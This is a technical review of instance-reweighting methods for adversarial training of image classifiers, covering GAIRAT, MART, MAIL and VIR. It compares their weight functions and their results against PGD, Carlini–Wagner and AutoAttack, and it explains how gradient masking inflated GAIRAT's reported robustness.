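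In practice, adversarial training of image classifiers is far from the limit that the theory describes. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of example weights began to fade only long after the network had fitted all its training data. Researchers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most uneven weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. The 100-epoch runs in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* never fitted all their perturbed training images, and they used weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty.

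The theory allows for a benefit from favouring attackable points, but it implies that the benefit comes from stopping early, regularising or lacking capacity, and that it should shrink as those limits loosen. This dependence also makes the weights hard to interpret. Byrd and Lipton object that when an L2 penalty preserves the weights' effect, the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter, although the two have no obvious connection. The same weighting scheme could therefore have a strong effect in one training run and almost none in another.

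### Using a limited training budget well

Even if all weights lead to the same boundary in the end, some may get there faster. For linear models on separable data, Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the direction of the parameters after *t* steps and the maximum-margin direction, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^{*}\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^{*}\log t}$$

Here *n* is the number of points and γ* is the largest achievable margin. *M* limits how extreme the weights can be. The term $D_{KL}(p^*\|w)$ measures how much the weights *w* differ from an ideal set *p*\*, which puts all its weight on points closest to the final boundary. Moving weight towards those points shrinks the bound. Training for longer also helps, but very slowly. The bound depends on log *t*, so halving it would take the square of the original number of steps.

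This is probably the best theoretical support for favouring points near the boundary. Xu and colleagues also found faster convergence in small two-dimensional experiments. When they let a second model learn the weights, it gave small-margin points more weight at first, and the weights later evened out.

However, the distances that matter here are to the *final* boundary, which is unknown during training, while attackability measures distance to the current one. Early in training, the two distances may be barely related. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* allows for this with an optional initial period of equal weights. The bound also assumes that the model can separate the data, so it can't justify favouring attackable points in a model that lacks the capacity to do so. In such a model, different weights lead to different final models, so faster training doesn't help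 if it leads to the wrong one.

### Generalising to new images

Weights could also help the model classify new images better. People traditionally weight data because the test set has a different mix of cases from the training set. If night-time photographs make up 10% of the training set but half the test set, each one should count for more in training. Xu and colleagues give an error bound for this situation that favours weights matching the ratio between the two mixes.

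In the standard robustness benchmarks, however, training and test images come from the same source, so that ratio is 1 for every image and, by this argument, the weights should be equal. Someone who cared most about the worst-served group of images, rather than average robust accuracy, would have a reason to use unequal weights. Distributionally robust optimisation has that aim, and trains on the least favourable mix of the data within some limit. But Zhai and colleagues classify most versions of it as reweighting, so their results about the fading effect of weights apply to those versions too.

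The remaining possibility is that weights reduce overfitting. One result in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* fits this explanation better than the capacity argument. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reweighting produced more errors on perturbed training images than equal weights did, but fewer on perturbed test images. If the weights had mainly corrected the surrogate loss, as in the worked example, training errors should have fallen. Assuming PGD measured both errors accurately, reweighting seems to have acted more like a regulariser, making the model fit its training set less closely.

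### Support vectors, AdaBoost and focal loss

The idea of concentrating on difficult points is much older than adversarial training. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compares its method with support vector machines, AdaBoost and focal loss.

A support vector machine finds the maximum-margin boundary, and only the points nearest to it, the support vectors, determine where it lies. In the worked example these are the five attackable positives and the ten negatives, so deleting all 300 guarded points would give the same boundary. This is limited support for prioritising, because the support vectors are identified by solving the whole problem, not chosen at the start. Removing the guarded points also caused five errors at slope 1, where the model couldn't lower its loss on all groups at once.

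AdaBoost trains a series of simple classifiers, raising the weights of the points that each one got wrong before training the next, and combines them all in a weighted vote. The simple classifiers have limited capacity, so this is closer to the situation in the capacity argument. But the old classifiers keep their votes, so a point that loses weight still benefits from the earlier rounds. Adversarial training usually updates a single network, which can lose its robustness on points that get little weight. AdaBoost is also known to handle wrong labels poorly, because a mislabelled point can keep gaining weight.

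Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each point by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 2, a common choice, the multiplier is 0.01 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. In the worked example at slope 1, applying focal loss to the worst-case inputs gives a threshold of about 0.66 and no errors, without any measure of distance. Adding the 20 mislabelled points moves the threshold to about 2.5, and the model then misclassifies the five attackable positives, so focal loss has the same weakness as weighting by attackability.

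Robust statistics takes the opposite approach, limiting the influence of points that fit badly on the assumption that many of them are errors. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* describes this as a separate branch of weighting, meant for data with outliers, and places its own method in the branch that looks for hard examples. The choice between the two depends on how many of the badly fitted points are correctly labelled, which can't be determined from a model's loss on them.

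### The blocking effect

Focal loss already favours difficult points, but *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that adversarial training needs a separate measure of distance from the decision boundary, such as a count of attack steps. In ordinary training, loss is a reasonable guide to importance, since points near the boundary have a large loss and distant ones have almost none. Adversarial training repeatedly shows the model the perturbations that raise its loss most, so the model learns to prevent large losses. The paper calls this the blocking effect and argues that it makes the size of the loss less useful for telling important points from unimportant ones.

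A model whose predictions must stay stable around every training image tends to have outputs that change gradually, which makes losses more alike. The worked example shows the effect of slope on its own. At slope 1 and a threshold of 0.59, the worst-case loss on an attackable positive is about ten times the loss on a guarded one. At slope 5, with the threshold at its best value, the ratio is roughly 250,000. Guarded points therefore add almost nothing to the cross-entropy loss when the slope is steep, even without weighting, but hundreds of them can outweigh a few attackable points when it is shallow.

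But even when the differences in loss are smaller, the loss in the example still ranks the positives by distance at every slope, because the attack lowers all their scores by the same amount. A steeper function of the loss, such as focal loss, can then restore the emphasis. In a deep network, the output can be steeper around some images than others, so loss and distance may rank images differently, and step counts could provide extra information in that case.

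The main experiments in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compare reweighted training with unweighted training, so they can't show that step counts are a better basis for weights than losses. A fair test would compare both kinds of weights on the same network, with the same spread. There is some evidence that loss remains informative under attack, since the groups that Liu and colleagues formed by average loss behaved very differently during training. But an average over a whole run is less noisy than the loss at one moment, and the blocking effect concerns the loss at one moment.

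Step counts are also coarse, because a ten-step attack sorts images into at most eleven levels. Every image that the model misclassifies without an attack falls into the lowest level, whether it is a near miss or a mislabelled image far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The loss can separate these two cases, because it is much larger for the mislabelled image. So even if the blocking effect makes loss a poor way to rank points the model gets right, loss may still be the better guide to which errors are worth correcting.

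## How does reweighting by attackability work, and what did it gain?

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* proposes GAIRAT, which uses the count of attack steps to set the weight on each image's loss. Counting the steps adds almost no computation because PGD already calculates the model's output at each one.

### From attack steps to weights

Each training update has four stages:

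1. Run PGD on every image in the batch for *K* steps, usually ten. Before each step, check whether the model still classifies the image correctly, and if so, add one to that image's count, κ.
2. Convert each κ into a weight ω, which gets smaller as κ grows.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
4. Multiply the loss on each perturbed image by its normalised weight, add up the results and update θ.

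An image that the model misclassifies before any attack has κ = 0. If the third step of PGD causes a lasting error, κ is 3. PGD continues to step *K* even after the model errs, so the model trains on the full-strength perturbation. The algorithm checks for an error before each step, so it never checks the result of the last one. With ten steps, κ = 10 therefore covers both the images that the model still classifies correctly after the whole attack and those that it misclassifies only after the tenth step.

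The main weight function is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so ω runs from 0 to 1. The setting λ determines where the weight drops. With *K* = 10, ω passes 0.5 at κ = 5 + λ.

| κ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω at λ = −1 | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.000006 |
| ω at λ = 0 | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

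An infinite λ gives every image a weight of 1, which is standard adversarial training.

The paper calls the best choice of ω an open question and selects its function by trial. It compared the tanh function with a straight line, which falls only from 1 to 0.09, and a gentler S-curve. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tanh gave the highest PGD-20 accuracy. Lowering λ, which shifts more weight towards attackable images, raised PGD-20 accuracy further but reduced clean accuracy.

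### How few images count

Consider a batch of ten images. The model misclassifies two of them without an attack, two more give way after three and five steps, and the other six have κ = 10. At λ = −1, the weights are as follows:

| Images | κ | ω for each | Share of total weight for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two misclassified | 0 | 0.9997 | 33.3% |
| One attackable | 3 | 0.88 | 29.4% |
| One intermediate | 5 | 0.12 | 4.0% |
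| Six guarded | 10 | 0.000006 | 0.0002% |

A standard way to summarise uneven weights is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\omega_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\omega_i^2}$$

It equals 10 if all ten images have the same weight and 1 if a single image has all the weight. Here it is about 3.2, compared with about 3.8 at λ = 0.

GAIRAT therefore works much like selection. Here, a misclassified image counts about 160,000 times as much as a guarded one, and the six guarded images together have about 0.001% of the weight. In the earlier illustration with made-up weights, each guarded image had 4%. Unlike a pruned image, though, a guarded one can regain its weight later in training.

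Because the weights are normalised within each batch, an image's influence also depends on the other images in its batch. If the image with κ = 5 shared a batch with nine guarded images, it would have 99.95% of the weight. In a batch of ten guarded images, each would have 10%, as in standard training.

### Is κ a reliable measure?

Since ω drops so steeply, an error of one or two steps in κ can determine whether an image has any influence. At λ = −1, moving from κ = 4 to κ = 6 cuts the weight by a factor of 28.

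The paper treats κ times the step size α as an approximate distance to the decision boundary. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, this can hold for at most four steps, because a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit by then. After that, PGD only searches within the same budget, so a κ above four reflects the difficulty of the search more than the distance to the boundary.

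*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) raises two further objections. First, κ depends on the path that the attack takes, so the same image can look safe under one attack but not under another. In the paper's test on one image, PGD stalled after about 14 of its 50 steps without causing an error, which gave the image the maximum count of 50. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model on the same image after about 15 steps.

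They also object that the highest value of κ is ambiguous. They found that the attack had succeeded on some CIFAR-10 training images with κ = 10. By the method's own logic, these images need attention, yet they get almost no weight. They propose replacing κ with a continuous measure, the gap between the model's probability for the correct class and its highest probability for any other class.

### Burn-in and misclassified images

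GAIRAT weights all points equally at first, while distances to the decision boundary are still unreliable. In the main experiments, this burn-in period lasted until the learning rate was first cut, after 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and 60 of 120 for a Wide ResNet. Shorter burn-in periods raised robust accuracy more but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Longer ones gave a smaller gain and left clean accuracy unchanged.

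After burn-in, misclassified images get the largest weight. The reasoning is that if an image that is easy to push across the boundary should get a large weight, one already on the wrong side should get at least as much. Wang, Liu and colleagues also give misclassified images the largest weights, for the same reason. However, the formal objective in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* constrains only the weights of correctly classified images, which must not increase with distance from the boundary. The choice to weight misclassified images most rests on the paper's decision to set outliers aside.

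The choice affects many images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and it still misclassified 13% of the clean training images. At that rate, a batch of 128 would contain about 17 images with κ = 0, all at nearly full weight.

### The reported gains

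The main experiment in the GAIRAT paper used a large network, WRN-32-10, on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0. It also tested GAIR-FAT, which combines GAIRAT with friendly adversarial training (FAT), a method from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020). FAT stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the input, or a few steps later, so the model trains on milder perturbations. GAIR-FAT weights these perturbations by κ.

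The table gives medians over five random seeds. PGD+ is a more thorough attack than PGD-20, with 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Method | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| FAT | best | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | best | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| GAIR-FAT | best | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |
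| Standard | last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| FAT | last | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |
| GAIRAT | last | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |
| GAIR-FAT | last | 88.44% | 50.64% | 47.51% |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT raised PGD-20 accuracy by 5.85 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.17. GAIR-FAT raised PGD-20 accuracy by 4.25 points and clean accuracy by 1.67. These gains were large for a change to the weights alone, and the standard deviations were at most 0.61 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also reports gains on SVHN and with smaller networks.

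The comparison at the best checkpoint shows that GAIRAT did more than reproduce the benefit of early stopping, at least against PGD. Standard training reached its best PGD-20 accuracy at epoch 60 or 61, around the first cut in the learning rate. GAIRAT kept improving until epoch 90 or 92, around the second cut.

Under PGD+, GAIRAT's advantage at the best checkpoint shrinks from 5.85 to 4.33 points. Its accuracy falls by 5.3 points from the best checkpoint to the last, about as much as that of standard training (5.2), and ends below standard training's best checkpoint (50.32% against 51.28%). So GAIRAT delayed robust overfitting in this experiment but did not remove it, and early stopping was still worthwhile.

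A separate experiment applied the weights to TRADES, using WRN-34-10 and λ = −1. TRADES generates its perturbations without using the label, so the weights apply only to the loss on the clean image, not to the penalty on the perturbed one. PGD-20 accuracy at the best checkpoint rose 6.9 points, from 56.43% to 63.32%, while PGD+ accuracy rose only 2.4 points, from 54.33% to 56.77%. PGD+ uses more steps and restarts, so the larger gain may partly reflect the weakness of PGD-20.

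### Do guarded images crowd out the rest?

The paper attributes the gain to how GAIRAT handles guarded images, which become more numerous during standard training. After the first cut in the learning rate, the paper's ResNet-18 correctly classified most of the perturbed images it trained on. The paper argues that training on these images mainly reinforces what the model has already learned and leaves the few misclassified images with little influence, which leads to robust overfitting. GAIRAT is meant to prevent this by giving the guarded majority less weight.

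The paper also measured how steeply the loss changes at slightly perturbed test images that the model has just begun to misclassify, which roughly indicates how sharply the decision boundary bends near them. The steepness rose abruptly each time the learning rate dropped, and the paper concludes that the boundary becomes more winding as training begins to fine-tune it.

An experiment with FAT supports the link to overfitting. When FAT added only a few attack steps after the model's first error, the number of guarded images grew slowly and robust overfitting did not occur. Adding GAIRAT's weights then neither helped nor hurt. With more extra steps, slight overfitting appeared and the weights helped.

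But this doesn't show that crowding out causes the overfitting. If guarded images kept the model from learning enough from attackable ones, the loss on difficult images should level off late in training, but Liu and colleagues found that it fell fastest then. GAIRAT's higher error on perturbed training images also counts against this explanation.

GAIRAT may instead work by adding noise. If only a third of each batch has much influence, each update is noisier, and noisy updates can limit overfitting on their own. Randomly shuffling the same weights among the images in each batch would test this, but the paper does not report this control.

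### The Carlini–Wagner attack

All the gains described so far are against PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which GAIRAT also uses in training and to calculate κ. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack is instead designed to raise the score of the strongest wrong class above that of the correct class, usually with PGD steps in this literature.

In an appendix, the GAIRAT paper reports that accuracy under C&W fell to around 40% for both GAIRAT and standard training with ResNet-18. Those figures would leave little or none of GAIRAT's advantage. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between training on PGD perturbations and testing on C&W ones, which it calls a common defect of defences that rely on experiment instead of proof.

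Later tests were worse for GAIRAT. Wang, Liu and colleagues, a team that includes three of the GAIRAT paper's authors, compared the two methods over five runs per network:

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% |
| WRN-32-10 | Standard | 87.80% | 49.43% | 53.38% |
| WRN-32-10 | GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 45.57% |

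The gain against PGD persisted even with 100 steps, but GAIRAT did worse than standard training under C&W, by 11.8 points on ResNet-18 and 7.8 on WRN-32-10. The figure of around 40% matches their result for GAIRAT but not for standard training. The GAIRAT paper gives neither exact numbers nor attack settings for its C&W test, so the discrepancy is hard to explain. C&W is only one way to look for weaknesses that cross-entropy PGD misses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) instead rescales the network's output scores.

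### An earlier method based on confidence

Before GAIRAT, Wang, Zou and colleagues had proposed misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which also treats training images unequally, based on the model's confidence on the clean image.

They began by testing how much misclassified images matter. They took the 13% of training images that their eight-layer network got wrong and an equal number that it got right, then retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two sets differently.

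| Change to one set | Effect if misclassified | Effect if correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy drops sharply | Slight effect |
| One-step attack instead of PGD | Barely any effect | Robust accuracy tends to fall |
| Extra penalty for differences between clean and perturbed outputs | Clear improvement | Smaller improvement |

This is some of the most direct evidence for giving misclassified images special attention. It also seems to conflict with Kim and Wang's finding that leaving such images unperturbed protected tiny MNIST networks from collapse. Capacity may explain the difference. Leaving these images unperturbed makes the task easier, which helps a network close to collapse but makes one that trains normally less robust than it could have been.

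MART builds on the third result. For each image, it minimises

$$-\log p_y(\tilde x)-\log\!\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde x)\Big)+\beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the model's probability for class *k* on the clean image, and $p_k(\tilde x)$ is its probability on the perturbed image. The first term is the usual cross-entropy under attack, and the second penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. The third is the TRADES penalty for differences between the two outputs, multiplied by one minus the model's confidence in the correct label. β, usually 5 or 6, controls the strength of this third penalty.

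MART's weighting is much milder than GAIRAT's. An image with a clean confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 on the third term of the loss, and one with a confidence of 0.2 gets 0.8, a ratio of only eight to one. The first two terms keep their full weight for every image, so guarded images never drop out of training.

The two methods can also rank images differently. Suppose the model gives two clean images a confidence of 0.6 each, but PGD needs two steps to fool it on the first and nine on the second. MART gives both images the same weight, while GAIRAT at λ = 0 gives the first about 3,000 times the weight of the second.

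In their own tests with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Zou and colleagues reported a best PGD-20 accuracy of 58.56% for MART and 52.68% for standard training. This gain of 5.9 points is almost the same as GAIRAT's, but clean accuracy fell more than it did with GAIRAT, from 87.30% to 84.17%. MART was also more accurate under the C&W attack, at 54.58% compared with 50.73%.

The weighting accounts for only part of the gain, however. Removing the factor $1-p_y(x)$ lowered robust accuracy, but so did replacing the first two terms of the loss with plain cross-entropy. The gains also look smaller in later tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that MART and standard training scored almost the same under C&W on ResNet-18, at 51.59% and 51.61%, although MART led by 1.3 points on WRN-32-10. According to a list in the GAIRAT code repository, a MART model trained with extra unlabelled images had a reported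 robust accuracy of 65.04% but scored 56.29% under AutoAttack.

The GAIRAT paper applied its weights ω to MART to see where they have an effect. Multiplying MART's cross-entropy term by ω raised PGD-20 accuracy on ResNet-18. Replacing $1-p_y(x)$ with ω as the weight on the third term made little difference. Weighting by κ therefore seems to matter mainly when it is applied to the classification loss on perturbed images.

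Unlike both methods, *A3T* (2022) reduces the influence of misclassified images. It attributes the errors to nearby images of other classes, which prevent the model from fitting the misclassified ones. It therefore trains on lower-loss versions of the misclassified images, so that they affect the decision boundary less. This conflicts less with MART's preliminary experiment than it first appears, because Wang, Zou and colleagues found that misclassified images need some perturbation, but that a weak one worked about as well as a strong one.

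## Do the gains from reweighting survive stronger attacks?

GAIRAT's gains do not survive stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT models are much less robust than models trained with standard adversarial training. Later methods use less extreme weights and avoid most of this loss, and some beat TRADES. However, part of their improvement over TRADES probably comes from a stronger TRADES penalty rather than from weighting images unequally.

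### Scaling the network's scores

A small change to PGD exposed the problem. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change the model's predictions, because the same class still scores highest. But it makes the probabilities more extreme, which changes the cross-entropy loss and therefore the direction PGD moves.

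*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* applied this attack to a WRN-32-10 trained with GAIRAT's published code on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. The multipliers tested ranged from 0.01 to 100, and GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest at 10. The table compares the results at that multiplier with the previously reported results for ordinary PGD.

| Method | PGD-20, reported | PGD-20, scale 10 | PGD+, reported | PGD+, scale 10 |
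|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling had the opposite effect on the other two methods, whose accuracy was lowest at the usual scale of 1. At each method's worst scale, GAIRAT's PGD-20 accuracy is 43.89%, below the 46.73% reported for standard adversarial training.

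That comparison is rough because the figures come from different trained networks. The unscaled results come from the GAIRAT paper, while the scaled results come from a retrained GAIRAT model and a publicly available model for standard adversarial training. The 46.73% is also from the last checkpoint, and the same baseline reached 51.96% at its best checkpoint. Testing with AutoAttack was left for later work.

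### Why PGD overestimated GAIRAT's robustness

The evaluation attributes the result to gradient masking. GAIRAT almost ignores some training images, and scaling the logits gives PGD a stronger gradient to follow. This can't be the whole explanation, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A weaker gradient makes no difference unless it rounds to zero. The direction of the gradient probably matters more. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

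$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x\,(z_k-z_y)$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class *k*, $p_k$ is its probability and *y* is the correct class. Each term in the sum pushes the image towards one wrong class, and the probabilities determine how much each wrong class counts.

Suppose the model gives an image of a truck a logit of 1.5 for "truck", 1 for "car" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The easiest way to cause an error is to push the image towards "car". But "car" gets only 25% of the weight in the sum, and the eight unlikely classes share the other 75%. PGD therefore moves in a compromise direction that raises the loss but may not change the prediction. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the share of "car" to 99.96%, so the attack concentrates on the class most likely to overtake "truck".

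PGD doesn't need this scaling when the logits are larger. If the logits are 5 for "truck", 3 for "car" and 0 for the rest, "car" already has 72% of the weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 then brings the probability of "truck" within about two parts in a billion of 1, which causes the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in overconfident networks. This would explain why scaling weakened the attack on standard adversarial training and FAT.

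GAIRAT's weights could well produce small logits. Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss on images that the model classifies correctly and raises it on images that it gets wrong. With two classes, halving both logits raises the loss by 0.19 if the correct logit leads by 2, and lowers it by 0.81 if the correct logit trails by 2. GAIRAT gives guarded images almost no weight, which removes most of the pressure towards large logits, while the errors keep their full weight and still push towards small ones. The evaluation does not report the size of GAIRAT's logits, so this is an inference from how the model responds to scaling.

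Running more PGD steps does not reveal the problem, because every step uses the same misleading loss. GAIRAT's accuracy hardly fell even under 200 very small steps. Once the logits were scaled, PGD+, which also takes 200 steps in total, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points more than PGD-20.

Results from attacks that don't use the network's gradients support this diagnosis. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) tested WRN-34-10 models on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack. Standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 54.45% against 100 steps of PGD and 60.12% against Square Attack. PGD should be the stronger attack because it has full access to the network. But GAIRAT had a higher accuracy against PGD (57.09%) than against Square Attack (51.97%), probably because its gradients are misleading.

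### GAIRAT under AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes Square Attack and a version of PGD whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, so it should detect this weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues in 2021 and Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues in 2023 used AutoAttack to test GAIRAT models trained without extra data.

| Dataset | Network | Test | Standard | GAIRAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
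| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2021 | 44.90% | 33.35% | −11.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2023 | 47.92% | 32.89% | −15.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | 2021 | 48.46% | 40.30% | −8.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 2023 | 51.90% | 42.29% | −9.61 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 2021 | 46.58% | 37.00% | −9.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 2021 | 24.76% | 17.54% | −7.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 2023 | 18.06% | 12.92% | −5.14 |

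The standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.57 points, so chance can't explain these deficits. The 2023 paper also ran a second ensemble of attacks on the CIFAR-10 models, and the results were within half a point of AutoAttack's.

According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, the original GAIRAT model scored 59% against AutoAttack, but its training set included additional images with pseudo-labels (labels assigned by another model). The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation also used extra data and scored 59.53%. The extra images therefore probably account for most of GAIRAT's score. Finding out whether the weights helped at all would require a comparison with an unweighted model trained on the same images.

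### Weights based on probability margins

One possible fix is to replace the count of attack steps with a better measure. Two teams used the probability margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. It ranges from −1 for a confident error to 1 for a confident correct answer, and is 0 on the decision boundary. Both teams measured it on the perturbed image.

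Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, multiply each image's loss by

$$w=e^{-a\,m}$$

where *m* is the margin and *a* controls how uneven the weights are. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their method margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL) and use an S-shaped curve:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g(m-b)}}$$

*g* sets the steepness of the curve and *b* sets its midpoint. They then rescale the weights to average 1 in each batch. They chose *g* = 10 and *b* = −0.5 for standard adversarial training, and *g* = 2 and *b* = 0 for TRADES. In TRADES they weight only the penalty term, which leaves the loss on clean images unweighted.

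These settings produce very different weights. The table gives the weight at several margins relative to an image exactly on the boundary.

| Margin under attack | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL with standard training | 147 | 75 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Exponential weight, *a* = 2 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The weights in MAIL with standard training are about as extreme as GAIRAT's. MAIL also gives far more weight to images that the attack turns into confident errors than to images near the boundary, although proponents usually justify reweighting by the importance of points near the boundary.

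Under AutoAttack, MAIL did not improve on standard adversarial training for any of the four combinations of dataset and network that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 44.90% to 44.22% with ResNet-18, which is within the variation between runs, and from 48.46% to 47.10% with WRN-32-10, a drop larger than that variation. On SVHN, it fell by 5.5 points. MAIL was still far better than GAIRAT, and its accuracy against PGD-100 on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than GAIRAT's, so testing with PGD alone would have made MAIL look like a clear success.

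MAIL did better with TRADES. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.10% to 50.60% with ResNet-18 and from 53.40% to 53.90% with WRN-32-10. It rose by 3.4 points on SVHN and did not change noticeably on CIFAR-100. However, clean accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points with ResNet-18 and 2.4 points with WRN-32-10, and on SVHN by 4.0 points.

A stronger TRADES penalty would also lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy. MAIL's weights average 1, but they are largest on images with low margins under attack, which tend to have the largest penalties, so the total penalty goes up. Comparing MAIL with TRADES models trained at different penalty strengths would show whether it improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy or only moves along it.

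### Is the margin a better measure than the step count?

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute MAIL's advantage over GAIRAT to its use of the margin. In their comparison, which used TRADES on ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.60% with weights based on margins and 44.40% with weights based on step counts, the measure GAIRAT uses. But they used GAIRAT's steep weight function for the step counts and MAIL's gentle one for the margins, so the difference may not be due to the measure alone.

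Another of their experiments suggests that the fine detail of the measure matters little. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a step function that assigns 0.2 to images with margins above the threshold and 0.8 to the rest. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 50.30%, compared with 50.60% for the S-shaped curve. Sorting images into two groups thus kept nearly all of the benefit, as long as neither group's weight fell to zero.

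A third weight function did much worse, at 43.40%, below the 48.10% of unweighted TRADES. Its formula, as printed, gives zero weight to the images with the lowest margins and more weight as the margin rises. If the formula is correct, removing the TRADES penalty from the most attackable images considerably reduces robustness, although giving them nearly all the weight does not work either.

### An attacker who chooses the images

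Zeng and colleagues have a different aim from the other methods. Robust accuracy assumes that the attacker targets every test image equally often. They argue that a real attacker could concentrate on the vulnerable ones, so they also measure a weighted accuracy:

$$A=\frac{\sum_i e^{-a\,m_i}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{image } i \text{ is correct under attack}]}{\sum_i e^{-a\,m_i}}$$

Weighted accuracy is the chance that the model withstands an attacker who picks image *i* with a probability proportional to its weight. On CIFAR-10 with *a* = 2, a TRADES model with an ordinary PGD-20 accuracy of 53.38% has a weighted accuracy of only 19.78%. Training with the exponential weights raised weighted accuracy to 23.62%. On MNIST, the same change raised it from 52.15% to 66.71%, while ordinary robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

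Unequal weights make sense for this goal because the training weights match those used in the test. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, though, because *a* is arbitrary. An attacker who knows all the margins could always choose an image that the model gets wrong, and the weighted accuracy approaches zero as *a* grows.

The weights had little effect on ordinary PGD-20 accuracy. TRADES improved from 53.38% to 54.10%. Standard adversarial training went from 49.29% to between 49.08% and 49.53%, with values of *a* so small that the weights were almost equal.

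The result was less favourable under AutoAttack. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, measured 50.01% accuracy for this method with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, against 51.92% for standard adversarial training. They averaged over three runs and report standard deviations below 0.3 points, so the deficit is probably real at the settings they used.

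### Keeping a minimum weight

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL fail under strong attacks because guarded images lose almost all their influence. Their own method, vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), gives each image the weight

$$w=a\,e^{-g\,p_y(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)+b$$

The exponential is large when the model has little confidence in the correct class of the clean image *x*. The Kullback–Leibler term is large when the attack changes the model's output a lot. No image's weight can fall below the constant *b*.

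They tested the parts of this formula separately, using standard adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| Confidence term only | 54.50% | 45.48% |
| Both terms, no floor | 57.20% | 47.32% |
| Both terms, *b* = 0.007 | 56.42% | 48.21% |
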